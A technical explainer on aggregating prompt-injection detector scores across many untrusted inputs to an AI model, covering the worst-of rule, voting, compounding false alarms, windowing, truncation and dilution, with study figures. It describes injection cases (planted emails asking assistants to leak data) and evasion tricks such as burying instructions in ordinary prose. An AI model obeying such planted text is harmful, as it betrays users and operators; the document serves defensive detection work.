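# Combining prompt-injection detector verdicts on many untrusted inputs into one decision

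## The decision to be made

Prompt injection is text meant to make an AI system follow instructions that its user or operator (the company or developer that runs the system) did not give. A prompt-injection detector is a classifier that screens text for such instructions before it reaches the system's large language model. Detectors score one text at a time, but an AI assistant usually answers from many texts at once, such as the user's question, retrieved documents, an attachment and the output of a search tool. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for turning the scores into one decision to proceed, remove something or stop. With the same detector and the same texts, one plausible rule catches nine injections in ten and another catches practically none.

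### How a request comes together

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the week's correspondence about a supplier's contract. The assistant fetches the emails, opens the attached contract, looks up the supplier's web page and reads all of it together with the employee's question. An *input* is each separately supplied piece of text. A *request* is everything the assistant reads to carry out the task, and the final decision applies to the request.

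*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of the joining step. The application appends the outside data *d* to a prompt *p*, which contains the developer's instructions and the user's message, and sends the model a single string, sometimes with special delimiters to mark the parts. A sentence planted in a supplier's email therefore reaches the model in the same form as the employee's own question. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of these systems' security problems to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

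In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the operator's. In *indirect* prompt injection, the instructions arrive in third-party content, and the user is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot and other systems. An attacker can put the instructions on a web page, invisible to human visitors, and wait for a search to retrieve them. The attacker can also send them by email, or trick users into copying a snippet from the attacker's site and pasting it into their own prompt. An *untrusted input* is one that may contain text written by someone other than the user or operator, so a prompt with pasted material is untrusted.

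Some injections are crude, like a sample email in Microsoft's developer documentation that greets John, then tells "John's digital assistant" that John wants it to obey emails from a certain Trucy, and asks for private information. Others look like ordinary office mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that poses as a follow-up on restructuring materials and asks the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says classifiers do not usually catch attacks this well developed, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. If an injection gets the same score as ordinary mail, no way of combining scores will find it.

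### What a detector returns

A detector gives each text a *score*, typically a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to contain an injection. The builder picks a *threshold* and compares the score with it to get a yes-or-no *verdict*, where a yes is called a flag. High scores usually mean danger, but *PIShield* (2025) includes comparisons with detectors whose implementations flag *low* scores, so the builder needs to check the direction before taking the maximum of several scores. Some services return only verdicts. Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepts a user prompt and a list of documents and returns one true-or-false value for the prompt and one for each document, but no combined value for the request.

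A wrong verdict is either a *false positive*, which flags a benign text, or a *false negative*, which lets an injection pass. Missed injections are the obvious danger, but false positives also do damage. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a banking assistant whose password tool returned the message "Password updated." The detector PIGuard scored that message 1.00. An assistant that drops flagged outputs would then fail a task in which nothing malicious had happened.

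The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign items that the detector flags. The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of injected items that it flags. Both rates must specify what counts as an item, because software often cuts a long input into short stretches, called *windows*, and scores each one separately. An FPR of 1% means something very different per window, per input and per request.

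Raising the threshold lowers both rates together. Jacob and colleagues measured the exchange for their own detector, using thresholds set to bring the FPR close to four targets:

| Threshold | Benign texts flagged (FPR) | Injected texts flagged (TPR) | Injected texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Higher | 0.5% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Higher still | 0.1% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
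| Highest | 0.05% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

From the top row to the bottom, false alarms fall by a factor of twenty and misses rise by a factor of ten. The figures probably overstate the detector's performance slightly, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they tested on. They recommend that others use a separate validation set.

Threshold values are hardly comparable between detectors. On the same data, Meta's PromptGuard flagged 2.9% of benign texts and 22.8% of injected ones at its default threshold of 0.5. Even at a threshold of 0.99988, it still flagged 1.0% of benign texts, and it flagged only 12.8% of injected ones.

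A detector that ranks inputs well can still make poor decisions at a particular threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) centres its evaluation on this distinction. A common measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random injected text outscores a random benign one. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard had a higher AUC than its rival InjecGuard, 0.874 to 0.765. But with both thresholds set for 1% false positives, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of injections and PromptGuard 12.8%. The second comparison matters to builders because a live system runs at one threshold and most of its traffic is harmless.

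How much harm false alarms do depends on the *base rate*, the share of real requests that contain an injection. Suppose a detector with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90% checks 10,000 requests of one text each, ten of which contain an injection. It flags nine of the ten attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 benign requests. Although the detector's rates sound excellent, only about one in twelve of its alarms is correct.

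### The running example

A request contains 20 untrusted inputs, at most one of which contains an injection. As before, the detector flags 1% of benign inputs and 90% of injected ones. Its errors are independent, so a mistake on one input does not change the chance of a mistake on another. These assumptions hold unless stated otherwise.

The rates are optimistic but plausible. Studies in this area often set thresholds for an FPR of 1%, as *PVDetector* (2026) does. Liu ran fifteen detectors on tool outputs from two simulated environments for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and compared their detection rates at the same FPR. The best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% and 57.9%, and PIGuard caught 2.1% on AgentDojo. Liu treats these detection rates as upper bounds because all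 the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would evade it more often.

The false positive rate can also be far above 1% when benign texts discuss topics such as security or instructions. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that flagged 1.2% of benign texts resembling its training data. The same detector flagged 31% of harmless prompts that they had selected from public collections for touching on security, instructions and similar topics. An assistant that serves a security team would process such texts routinely, and its twenty documents would tend to trigger the detector together. Of the example's assumptions, independence is the most likely to fail in practice.

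Any rule that requires several flags faces a harder case when only one input is injected. This case is also realistic, because someone who controls one web page or email account does not usually control the other nineteen sources.

### Many inputs or many detectors

A set of verdicts can come from one detector applied to many inputs or from many detectors applied to one input. These two cases look alike in a log file but need different treatment.

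When one detector checks twenty inputs, each verdict is about whether a different input, such as an email or a web page, contains an injection. A single positive verdict, if correct, makes the whole request unsafe, because the model reads all twenty inputs. Nineteen clean inputs are no evidence that the twentieth is clean. When several detectors check the same input, their verdicts are all about the same fact, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong, and it makes sense to check each verdict against the others.

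Majority voting was made for that job. Put three detectors on one text, each with the example's rates and with independent errors, and flag the text when at least two of them do. A false alarm now needs two simultaneous mistakes:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The detection rate becomes

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972, or 97.2%.

Both errors shrink, which moving a threshold can never achieve.

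In the running example of twenty inputs, the same vote requires at least 11 flags for a majority. If one input contains an injection, the detector will probably flag it, but a majority would then require at least ten more flags, all of them false alarms among the nineteen benign inputs. The chance of that is less than one in a quadrillion. A better detector would not help, because even a perfect one would flag only the injected document, and the vote would be nineteen to one in favour of proceeding.

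The *worst-of rule* flags the request if the detector flags any input. It keeps the detection rate at 90% or above, but false alarms increase with the number of inputs, as *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) shows for documents cut into windows. A rule that turns many scores or verdicts into one is called an *aggregation rule*.

Voting among detectors has its own weakness, because the figures above hold only if the detectors' errors are independent. Three detectors that always make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one. NIST raises a related worry that detection systems built on language models may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. It also describes a defence called SmoothLLM, which generates several randomly altered copies of one prompt and pools the model's outputs. Pooling is at least the right kind of operation there, because the outputs are all judgments about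 one text.

Voting also works poorly when detectors are good at catching different attacks. Liu broke down detection by attack type on a third benchmark, BIPIA, with each detector set to a 1% false positive rate. A small classifier called Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that tamper with how the assistant answers the user's question, but only 16% of one class of code attack. A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge caught 61% of those code attacks, but only 1% of the tampering injections. Requiring both to agree would catch at most 1% of the tampering injections and 16% of the code attacks. For a pair like this, it makes more sense to flag an input when either detector does, with thresholds strict enough to offset the extra false alarms.

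Many systems run several detectors on each of many inputs. Three detectors on twenty inputs yield sixty verdicts, and if all three catch an injection in one input, pooling the verdicts would leave those three outnumbered by the other 57. The builder should first combine the three verdicts on each input, by a vote or some other method, and then apply a rule across the twenty results. The windows of a long document should be treated like separate inputs, since an injection in one window is enough to make the whole document unsafe.

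### The choices, in order

The builder has five things to settle, and the order matters because each choice fixes what the later ones are about.

1. **What to score.** The detector can run on windows, on whole inputs or on the entire request as one string. A threshold tuned for one of these does not carry over to another.
2. **Which aggregation rule.** The worst-of rule is the usual starting point. Others count flags, average scores or convert scores into probabilities before combining them.
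3. **Which thresholds.** Choosing a threshold from data with known labels is called *calibration*, as is using such data to convert scores into probabilities. A builder may want one threshold everywhere or a stricter standard for some sources than for others.
4. **Which action.** A flag does not have to stop anything. Microsoft reports "detected" and "filtered" as separate values and lets the builder choose between annotating and blocking. Dropping one email out of twenty costs the user much less than refusing the task, so the right action also depends on which input the flag concerns.
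5. **Which test.** Published error rates mostly describe single texts. The builder needs to know how many harmless requests the finished system interrupts and how many injected ones it lets through, and that takes a test on whole requests.

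## The default rule: flag the request if any input is flagged

Under the worst-of rule, a flag on any one input flags the whole request. If the detector gives N inputs the scores s₁ to s_N and the threshold is t, the rule flags the request when

max(s₁, …, s_N) ≥ t.

The builder can therefore store the highest score as the request's score and try other thresholds later without rerunning the detector. This works only when all the scores come from the same detector.

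Flagging a request if any input is flagged is a natural default because one injected input is enough to do harm. With a perfect detector, this rule would decide every request correctly. An attacker who can add files to a shared folder also gains nothing by surrounding a poisoned document with harmless ones, because extra documents can't lower the highest score.

The drawback is that one flagged input is enough to stop the request. Anyone who can write one of the inputs can do this deliberately by planting text that sets off the detector. Far more often, the detector flags an ordinary input by mistake.

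### How false alarms add up

Let p be the false-positive rate per input. The detector passes a given benign input with probability 1 − p. If its errors are independent, it passes all N inputs of a benign request with probability (1 − p)^N. A single mistake anywhere flags the request, so

per-request FPR = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the running example, p is 1% and N is 20. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.818, the rule flags 18.2% of benign requests. The table shows this rate for different numbers of inputs, along with the detection rate when one input contains an injection.

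| Untrusted inputs | Benign requests flagged | Injected requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 91.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 96.3% |

With 69 inputs, the rule flags half of all benign requests. The same happens with a single long document if the detector scores it window by window.

For small numbers of inputs, the per-request false-alarm rate is close to N × p, which is 20% in the running example. The rate can't exceed N × p, whether or not the errors are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. It also can't be lower than p, which it equals if the detector always errs on all twenty inputs or on none. The true rate for twenty inputs is therefore between 1% and 20%, and it is near 20% if the errors are independent. A builder who assumes independence will usually overestimate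 the false-alarm rate, as long as p is accurate.

When attacks are rare, an 18.2% false-alarm rate means that almost all the alarms reviewers see are false. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests with one text each, ten of them injected, about one alarm in twelve was correct. With twenty inputs per request, the same detector produces about 1,820 false alarms and nine correct ones, so reviewers would look at roughly 200 alarms for each real attack detected.

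In an AI agent, the inputs often arrive one at a time, as each tool returns its output. Stopping at the first flag gives the same per-request rate as checking everything at the end, but N is not known in advance and grows with the length of the task. The detector will rarely interrupt an employee's request about one email, but it will interrupt more than half of requests to summarize a hundred.

A builder can reduce N by screening fewer sources. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets developers exempt trusted sources from its scan for document attacks, and Microsoft suggests considering this to address false positives. If ten of the twenty inputs in the running example were exempt, the rule would flag 9.6% of benign requests instead of 18.2%. However, an injection in an exempt source would pass unchecked.

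### What happens to the detection rate

Let d be the detection rate per input, and suppose one of the N inputs contains an injection. The rule misses the attack only if the detector misses the injected input and also passes all the others, so

per-request TPR = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − p)^(N − 1).

For the running example, this is 1 − 0.1 × 0.99¹⁹, or 91.7%.

The detector still catches only 90% of individual injections. The extra 1.7 percentage points come from requests in which it missed the injection but falsely flagged a harmless input. Stopping the whole request still protects the user in these cases, but removing only the flagged input discards a harmless document and passes the injection to the model. Applications that remove inputs should therefore be designed for a 90% detection rate.

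Chance can account for nearly all of a per-request detection rate. Under the worst-of rule, a detector that flags 1% of texts at random would flag 63.4% of requests with 100 inputs, whether or not they contain an attack. A per-request detection rate therefore means little without the per-request false-positive rate. A test should also record whether the detector flagged the input containing the injection.

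If an attacker plants two injections in one request and the detector's errors on them are independent, both escape detection only 1% of the time, so trying several wordings at once is a poor strategy against this rule. But the errors are probably not independent, because most detectors give identical text the same score. For the same reason, a web page that escapes detection once will probably escape it for every user whose assistant reads it.

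### What existing tools return

Developers often have to write the code that flags a request if any input is flagged. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, returns separate verdicts. Microsoft recommends "review and action" after a positive verdict but gives no rule for combining the verdicts.

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a library that gives detectors a common interface, combines the separate verdicts into one decision. According to its page *Azure Prompt Shields*, the library marks a request valid only if Microsoft's service finds no attack in the prompt or in any document. The combined score is 1 or 0 because the service returns no finer scores. The library also keeps the result for each document, so the application can find which one was flagged.

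Google's Model Armor also applies a worst-of rule, but to filters instead of inputs. One call runs several filters on a text, including ones for prompt injection, malicious links, harmful content and sensitive data. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines the overall result as a match if at least one filter matches. If a builder then applies the worst-of rule to the overall results for twenty documents, a match by any filter on any document flags the request. A phone number in an email signature could stop the request if the sensitive-data filter looks for phone numbers. For a decision about injections, the builder should use the injection filter's own result, which the response lists separately.

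Model Armor leaves it to the application to combine verdicts on separate texts. For chat applications, Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* advises developers to send each new user message in its own call, without the conversation history.

In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the ApplyGuardrail function accepts a list of texts and returns one action for the whole list, either "intervened" or "none". When it blocks, one preset message replaces the output, as AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes. The InvokeGuardrailChecks function instead returns scores between 0 and 1 and blocks nothing. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* leaves the threshold and the action to the developer.

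AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* includes a message number with each finding of sensitive information but not with its prompt-attack scores. A developer who applies the worst-of rule by sending twenty emails in one call might therefore learn that one of them probably contains an injection without learning which. Making one call per email avoids the problem.

Bedrock can also leave some inputs without a verdict. When a developer calls a model through the function InvokeModel, the prompt-attack filter examines only text the developer has wrapped in special tags. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that without tags the filter does not run at all. A worst-of rule that doesn't check for missing verdicts would count an untagged document as clean.

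According to Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, the toolkit's `scan` function returns a decision, a reason and a score for one message, while `scan_replay` returns one result for a conversation, given as a list of messages. The guide gives no rule for combining single-message results into one, so a builder who wants the worst-of rule should scan the messages separately and merge the decisions in code. LlamaFirewall has three possible decisions: allow, block and ask a human. The worst-of rule still works if the builder ranks them by severity and takes the most severe.

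The security company Lakera may have the most convenient format for this purpose. Its service returns a single "flagged" value for each call and, on request, a breakdown showing the detector and message behind each detection. The application gets one decision for the whole request and can still act on the message that caused it.

### Fifteen detectors on whole tasks

The formula needs an error rate and assumes that errors are independent. We can check both against Liu's study of fifteen detectors, which reports how many individual tool outputs each detector flagged and how many tasks contained at least one flagged output. Liu calls such a task *blocked*, because the user loses the task whether the system drops the output or stops. Counting blocked tasks this way applies the worst-of rule to a whole task.

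AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks. To get benign outputs, Liu ran those calls in an attack-free environment, without a language model, and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. Since none of the outputs contained an injection, every flag on them was a false alarm. The same procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, produced 1,533 benign outputs from 675 tasks.

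To produce injected outputs, Liu planted attacks in the environment, reran the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. Liu calls this method *differential replay*. Liu first tried searching each output for the attack text, but AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output with one common attack as benign. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu put the attacks in product names, which a seller on a real marketplace could write.

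The results below are for benign outputs only, with each detector at its default threshold. The last column, which is not from Liu, applies the formula to Liu's per-output rates and the average number of outputs per task (about 3.5 for AgentDojo and 2.3 for τ-bench).

| Benchmark | Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
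| AgentDojo | PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 70.5% |
| AgentDojo | Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| AgentDojo | ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| τ-bench | ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 80.3% | 91.9% |
| τ-bench | Prismor | 46.2% | 67.7% | 75.5% |
| τ-bench | PIGuard | 11.0% | 20.9% | 23.3% |
| τ-bench | ProtectAI v1 | 5.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |

False alarms accumulate over a task. PIGuard flagged fewer than a third of AgentDojo's benign outputs but would have blocked well over half of the tasks. In most rows, though, the formula's figure is too high, and for Prompt Guard 1 it is off by 20 points.

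Part of the gap comes from applying the formula to the average number of outputs per task. Suppose a detector flags 30% of benign outputs, and one task has a single output while another has six. For the average of 3.5 outputs, the formula gives 71%. But the detector blocks the short task 30% of the time and the long one 88% of the time, which averages to 59%. Each extra output adds less to the chance of a block than the one before it, so when tasks differ in their number of outputs, the true rate is always below the formula's.

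Uneven task length explains only part of the shortfall. The first three detectors in the table flagged similar shares of outputs on the same 97 tasks, so task length alone would make them fall short of the formula by similar amounts. Their shortfalls are 2, 11 and 20 points, and the rest must come from how each detector's false alarms are distributed across tasks. Working back from the percentages, ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 outputs across 67 tasks, while Prompt Guard 1 flagged 108 across only 52. Prompt Guard 1's false alarms were clustered, and once one false alarm has blocked a task, more on the same task don't change the result.

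With 97 tasks, chance also affects the results. Liu gives a 95% interval of 51% to 70% for PIGuard's share of blocked tasks, and the formula's 70.5% is just outside it. Chance is unlikely to explain Prompt Guard 1's wider gap.

How much false alarms cluster within tasks depends on the texts as well as the detector. ProtectAI v1's 12 false alarms on AgentDojo fell in 12 different tasks, the most they could affect, while its 78 false alarms on τ-bench fell in only 46.

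### Why false alarms cluster

The inputs to one request tend to be similar. They may come from the same tool, in the same format and on the same subject, so a feature that makes the detector misclassify one input is likely to appear in others.

Liu found that format alone can have this effect. AgentDojo's outputs label each value with a field name. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate on one set of outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many injections. The detector Sheltron also takes a label for the text's source. On τ-bench, it flagged 85.6% of benign outputs when they were labeled "other" and 4.4% of the same outputs when they were labeled "tool result". A wrong label setting affects every tool output in a request at once.

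Clustering reduces the total number of flagged requests, but it can be very unfair to particular users. Suppose the detector in the running example makes all its mistakes on the one tenth of requests that come from a company's security team. It flags 10% of the benign inputs in those requests and none elsewhere, so the average is still 1% per input. Across the company, the worst-of rule now flags 8.8% of benign requests, less than half of the 18.2% under independence. But it flags 88% of the security team's benign requests, which makes the assistant practically useless to them. A builder who looked only at the company-wide rate would think clustering had helped.

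This is a reason to break down the per-request FPR by task type and source, and to count the flags in each flagged request. Many flags in one benign request suggest a common cause that the builder may be able to remove, such as a wrong label or leftover web-page code. Isolated flags on unrelated texts are harder to fix, and a stricter threshold may be the only remedy.

### Which error rate to put in

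A wrong value for p, the false-positive rate per input, can distort the estimate of how many tasks will be blocked far more than a wrong assumption about independence. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails in Liu's tests. A builder who put that rate into the formula would expect to block about 4% of tasks averaging 3.5 outputs. On AgentDojo, the detector would have blocked 69% of tasks, even though the outputs it flagged contained no instructions.

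False-positive rates measured on one set of tool outputs were a better guide to the rates on another set. Liu compared the detectors' rankings on different benchmarks using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For false-positive rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench, the correlation was 0.67, so roughly five out of six pairs of detectors kept their order. The rates themselves still changed a good deal. ProtectAI v2's went from 30.1% to 66.9%, so a builder needs to measure p on outputs from the agent's own tools.

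Detection rates transferred much less well. With each detector set to a 1% false-positive rate, detection rates on the two agent benchmarks had a correlation of 0.28. The correlation was 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA, a benchmark that plants attacks in emails, tables and code answers. PIGuard caught the most injections on BIPIA (95.1%) but ranked thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Prismor caught 72.2% on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

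Liu attributes this to training data, and the evidence for PIGuard is fairly convincing. Its published training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though none of the attack texts used in the main test. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of a tool output. Training on these texts did not help PIGuard detect them in tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained them and 55.8% of the outputs that contained the other attacks. Liu could not make this comparison for most of the other detectors because their developers have not published enough about the training data.

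Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms can make it miss most injections. On AgentDojo, PIGuard caught 73.1% of injections and flagged 20.0% of benign outputs at its default threshold. With the threshold raised to bring false alarms down to 1%, it caught 2.1% of injections.

The better detectors in the study raised few false alarms. Horizon-Labs blocked none of AgentDojo's tasks and 1.6% of τ-bench's, and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 blocked none on either. With these detectors, the worst-of rule blocks almost no benign tasks like these. But the tasks are short, the data is synthetic, and Liu replayed only the correct tool calls. A live agent that takes wrong turns will read more outputs. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of single outputs on τ-bench. If that rate held for requests with 20 independent inputs, the worst-of rule would flag 13% of the benign ones.

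## Choosing what to score: pieces, whole inputs or everything together

The calculations so far assume that each input gets one score. But an input can be a one-line message or a fifty-page contract, and the builder has to decide how much text the detector scores at a time. It can score short windows of each input, each input as a whole, or all the inputs joined into one string.

The choice matters because most detectors are small classifiers that can process only a limited amount of text at once. Developers state the limit in *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, and 512 tokens is roughly 380 English words. Suppose the 20 inputs in the running example are documents of 5,000 tokens each and the detector's limit is 512. The table applies the worst-of rule and assumes a 1% false-positive rate for every text the detector scores, whether that text is a piece, a whole input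 or all the inputs together.

| What the detector scores | Scores per request | Share of the text processed | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input, cut off at 512 tokens | 20 | 10% | 18.2% |
| Every input in windows of 512 tokens | 200 | 100% | 86.6% |
| All inputs joined, cut off at 512 tokens | 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The first and last options raise fewer false alarms largely because the detector skips most of the text. A real detector's error rate would also change with the unit it scores, sometimes by a lot.

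### Truncation

Software often *truncates* an overlong text, keeping the beginning and dropping the rest. Liu followed each detector's documentation and truncated long inputs for every detector except Sheltron and the Prompt Guard models. Most of the detectors that needed this had a limit of 512 tokens. Truncation probably had little effect on Liu's AgentDojo results, because the tool outputs there are short. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports a median of 597 characters for its own AgentDojo runs, well under the limit. Liu's AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence about long documents.

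*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in academic papers, CVs, code changes and email threads that ran to thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. The attacks worked at the beginning, middle and end. A detector that stops after 512 tokens would process about 5% of a 10,000-token paper, while the assistant reads all of it. If a builder must truncate the detector's input, the safest course is to give the assistant only the part that the detector scored. Otherwise the application should treat the rest as unchecked.

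Truncation can also break the detector's own prompt. Prismor, for example, places the text inside a chat template, and its documentation truncates the whole prompt at 512 tokens. If the input is long, this cuts off the marker after which the model should answer. Liu avoided the problem by truncating only the text inside the template.

### Dilution

Even when the whole input fits in a detector's window, a short injection can have little effect on the score because ordinary text surrounds it, a problem called *dilution*. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) measured dilution by scoring the same injections alone and then inside legal contracts. They used windows of 512 tokens for most detectors and 2,048 for Horizon Labs and Wolf Defender.

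The table covers four injections worded like typical instructions to a chatbot. The third column includes only the injections that the detector flagged on their own, inserted into contracts that it had classified as clean. The last column shows how often the detector flagged those contracts when Heimann and colleagues inserted harmless text instead.

| Detector | Injections recognised alone | Flagged inside a contract | Harmless insertions flagged |
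|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3 of 4 | 67% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0% |
| Horizon Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% | 38% |

ProtectAI v1 lost almost all of its ability to detect these injections. A lower threshold would not have helped, because across a wider set of nine injections it scored the injected contract above its clean version only about half the time. Horizon Labs kept almost all of its detection ability, but its 38% on harmless insertions suggests it was partly reacting to any change in the document.

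Prompt Guard 2, Wolf Defender and ProtectAI v1 missed all five of the other injections, which were worded like contract clauses, even when each was scored alone. Shorter windows can reduce dilution, but they can't help a detector that doesn't recognise the injection on its own.

*PISanitizer* (2025) attributes the difficulty of detecting injections in long contexts to their being only a small part of the text. The content of the surrounding text also affects this dilution. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), ProtectAI v2 gave a mildly worded injection a score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a harmless document, while meaningless padding of the same length *raised* the score. The detector therefore appears to treat ordinary prose as evidence of safety, so an attacker can lower the score by hiding an instruction in a normal document.

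Dilution doesn't necessarily protect the assistant, because an injected sentence that hardly changes a detector's score can still completely change the assistant's answer. In *LongPIBench*, simple injections in long synthetic papers made an undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B, give the rating the attacker wanted every time. The same model was harder to manipulate when it summarised email, and larger models may resist better.

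### How to score in windows

Windows address both problems. The detector processes all the text, and an injection makes up a larger share of whatever window it falls in. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose a window length L that is within the detector's limit.
2. Choose a *stride* S, the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next. If S is smaller than L, neighbouring windows overlap by L − S.
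3. Score every window, and make sure the last one reaches the end of the text.
4. Use the highest window score as the input's score, and store the position of that window.

A text of n tokens needs (n − L)/S + 1 windows, rounded up, where L is the window length and S is the distance between the starts of consecutive windows, both in tokens. Any injection no longer than the overlap fits entirely inside at least one window. Without overlap, a boundary can split even a short injection, and the detector may recognise neither part.

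Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the model card for the larger version, advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. It leaves the amount of overlap to them. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for an experimental security product built on Meta's detector, gives a default overlap of half a window. With 512-token windows, a 5,000-token document needs 19 scores instead of the 10 it would need without overlap.

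Meta reports in its model card that the detector takes 92.4 milliseconds per score on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, scoring the 200 non-overlapping windows in the running example one at a time would take about 18 seconds. Overlapping the windows by half would increase the count to 380 and the time to 35 seconds. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 is almost five times as fast, and scoring windows in batches should reduce the time further.

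*PromptLocate* (2025) divides a text where its meaning changes instead of using fixed windows, so that injected and clean text tend to end up in separate segments. It then searches groups of segments with a detector adapted to score segments rather than whole documents. It is meant to find an injection in a text already known to contain one, so that the application can remove it.

A very short window isn't always best, because some detectors often flag harmless fragments. Heimann and colleagues took harmless passages from the middle of contracts and scored them at 24 lengths. Prompt Guard 1 often flagged short fragments, but its false-positive rate dropped by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Two older detectors, deepset and DistilBERT, flagged nearly everything from about 24 tokens upwards. Changing the window length can change a detector's error rates, so a builder who changes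 it should measure them again.

The length of the scored text can change which detector design is best. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* compared 20 combinations of text encoder and classifier, and their ranking reversed between whole documents and 15-word windows. Tests on whole documents are therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector for windows.

### The second worst-of rule

Taking the highest window score is a worst-of rule, so false alarms accumulate within each input before the builder combines any inputs. If the detector flags 1% of benign windows and errs independently, it flags 9.6% of benign ten-window documents. Applying the worst-of rule across 20 such documents raises the false-alarm rate to the 86.6% in the first table. To keep the running example's 1% per input, the builder would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per window.

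Developers can easily overlook this step because library code often performs it. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, a helper class for running Meta's detector, splits texts of any length into chunks and returns only the highest chunk score for each text. A developer who passes in 20 documents gets 20 numbers back and may not realise that one is the maximum of two scores and another the maximum of fifty.

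*Defusing Explosive Prompts* shows how severe the effect can be. Its detector, DeFuse, scores 15-word windows with a stride of five words and takes the maximum score. To isolate the effect of length, the test documents were all cut from one collection of emails, at seven lengths, with 500 benign and 500 injected documents at each length. The threshold was always 0.5.

In the table below, AUC again means the chance that a random injected document outscores a random benign one. The fourth column applies the compounding formula with a false-positive rate of 2% per window and is not from the study.

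| Words | Windows in a benign document | Benign documents flagged | Formula at 2% per window | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 1.0000 |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 14.9% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% | 0.9999 |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% | 0.9997 |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100.0% | 99.97% | 0.9978 |

The study's length table lists 6 to 402 windows, four more in each row than the counts used here, because it counts the windows of the injected documents. False alarms come from benign documents, so their lower counts apply here.

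DeFuse flagged every benign 2,000-word document, but it ranked injected documents above benign ones almost perfectly. Nearly all long documents contain some window that scores above 0.5, but the injected windows score even higher. At the right threshold, DeFuse would have caught 96.8% of the injected documents without flagging any of the 500 benign ones. Catching every injected document would have meant flagging 29.6% of the benign ones.

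The formula fits well for documents of 100 to 1,000 words, where the observed rates imply that DeFuse flags between 1.8% and 2.1% of windows. For 20-word documents, the implied rate is 3.3%. Overlap may explain the difference, since neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words. In a longer document, one odd phrase can trigger several windows in a row but still produce only one flagged document. The 2% is therefore best understood as the rate that independent windows would need to produce the same document rates, and the true share of flagged windows may be higher.

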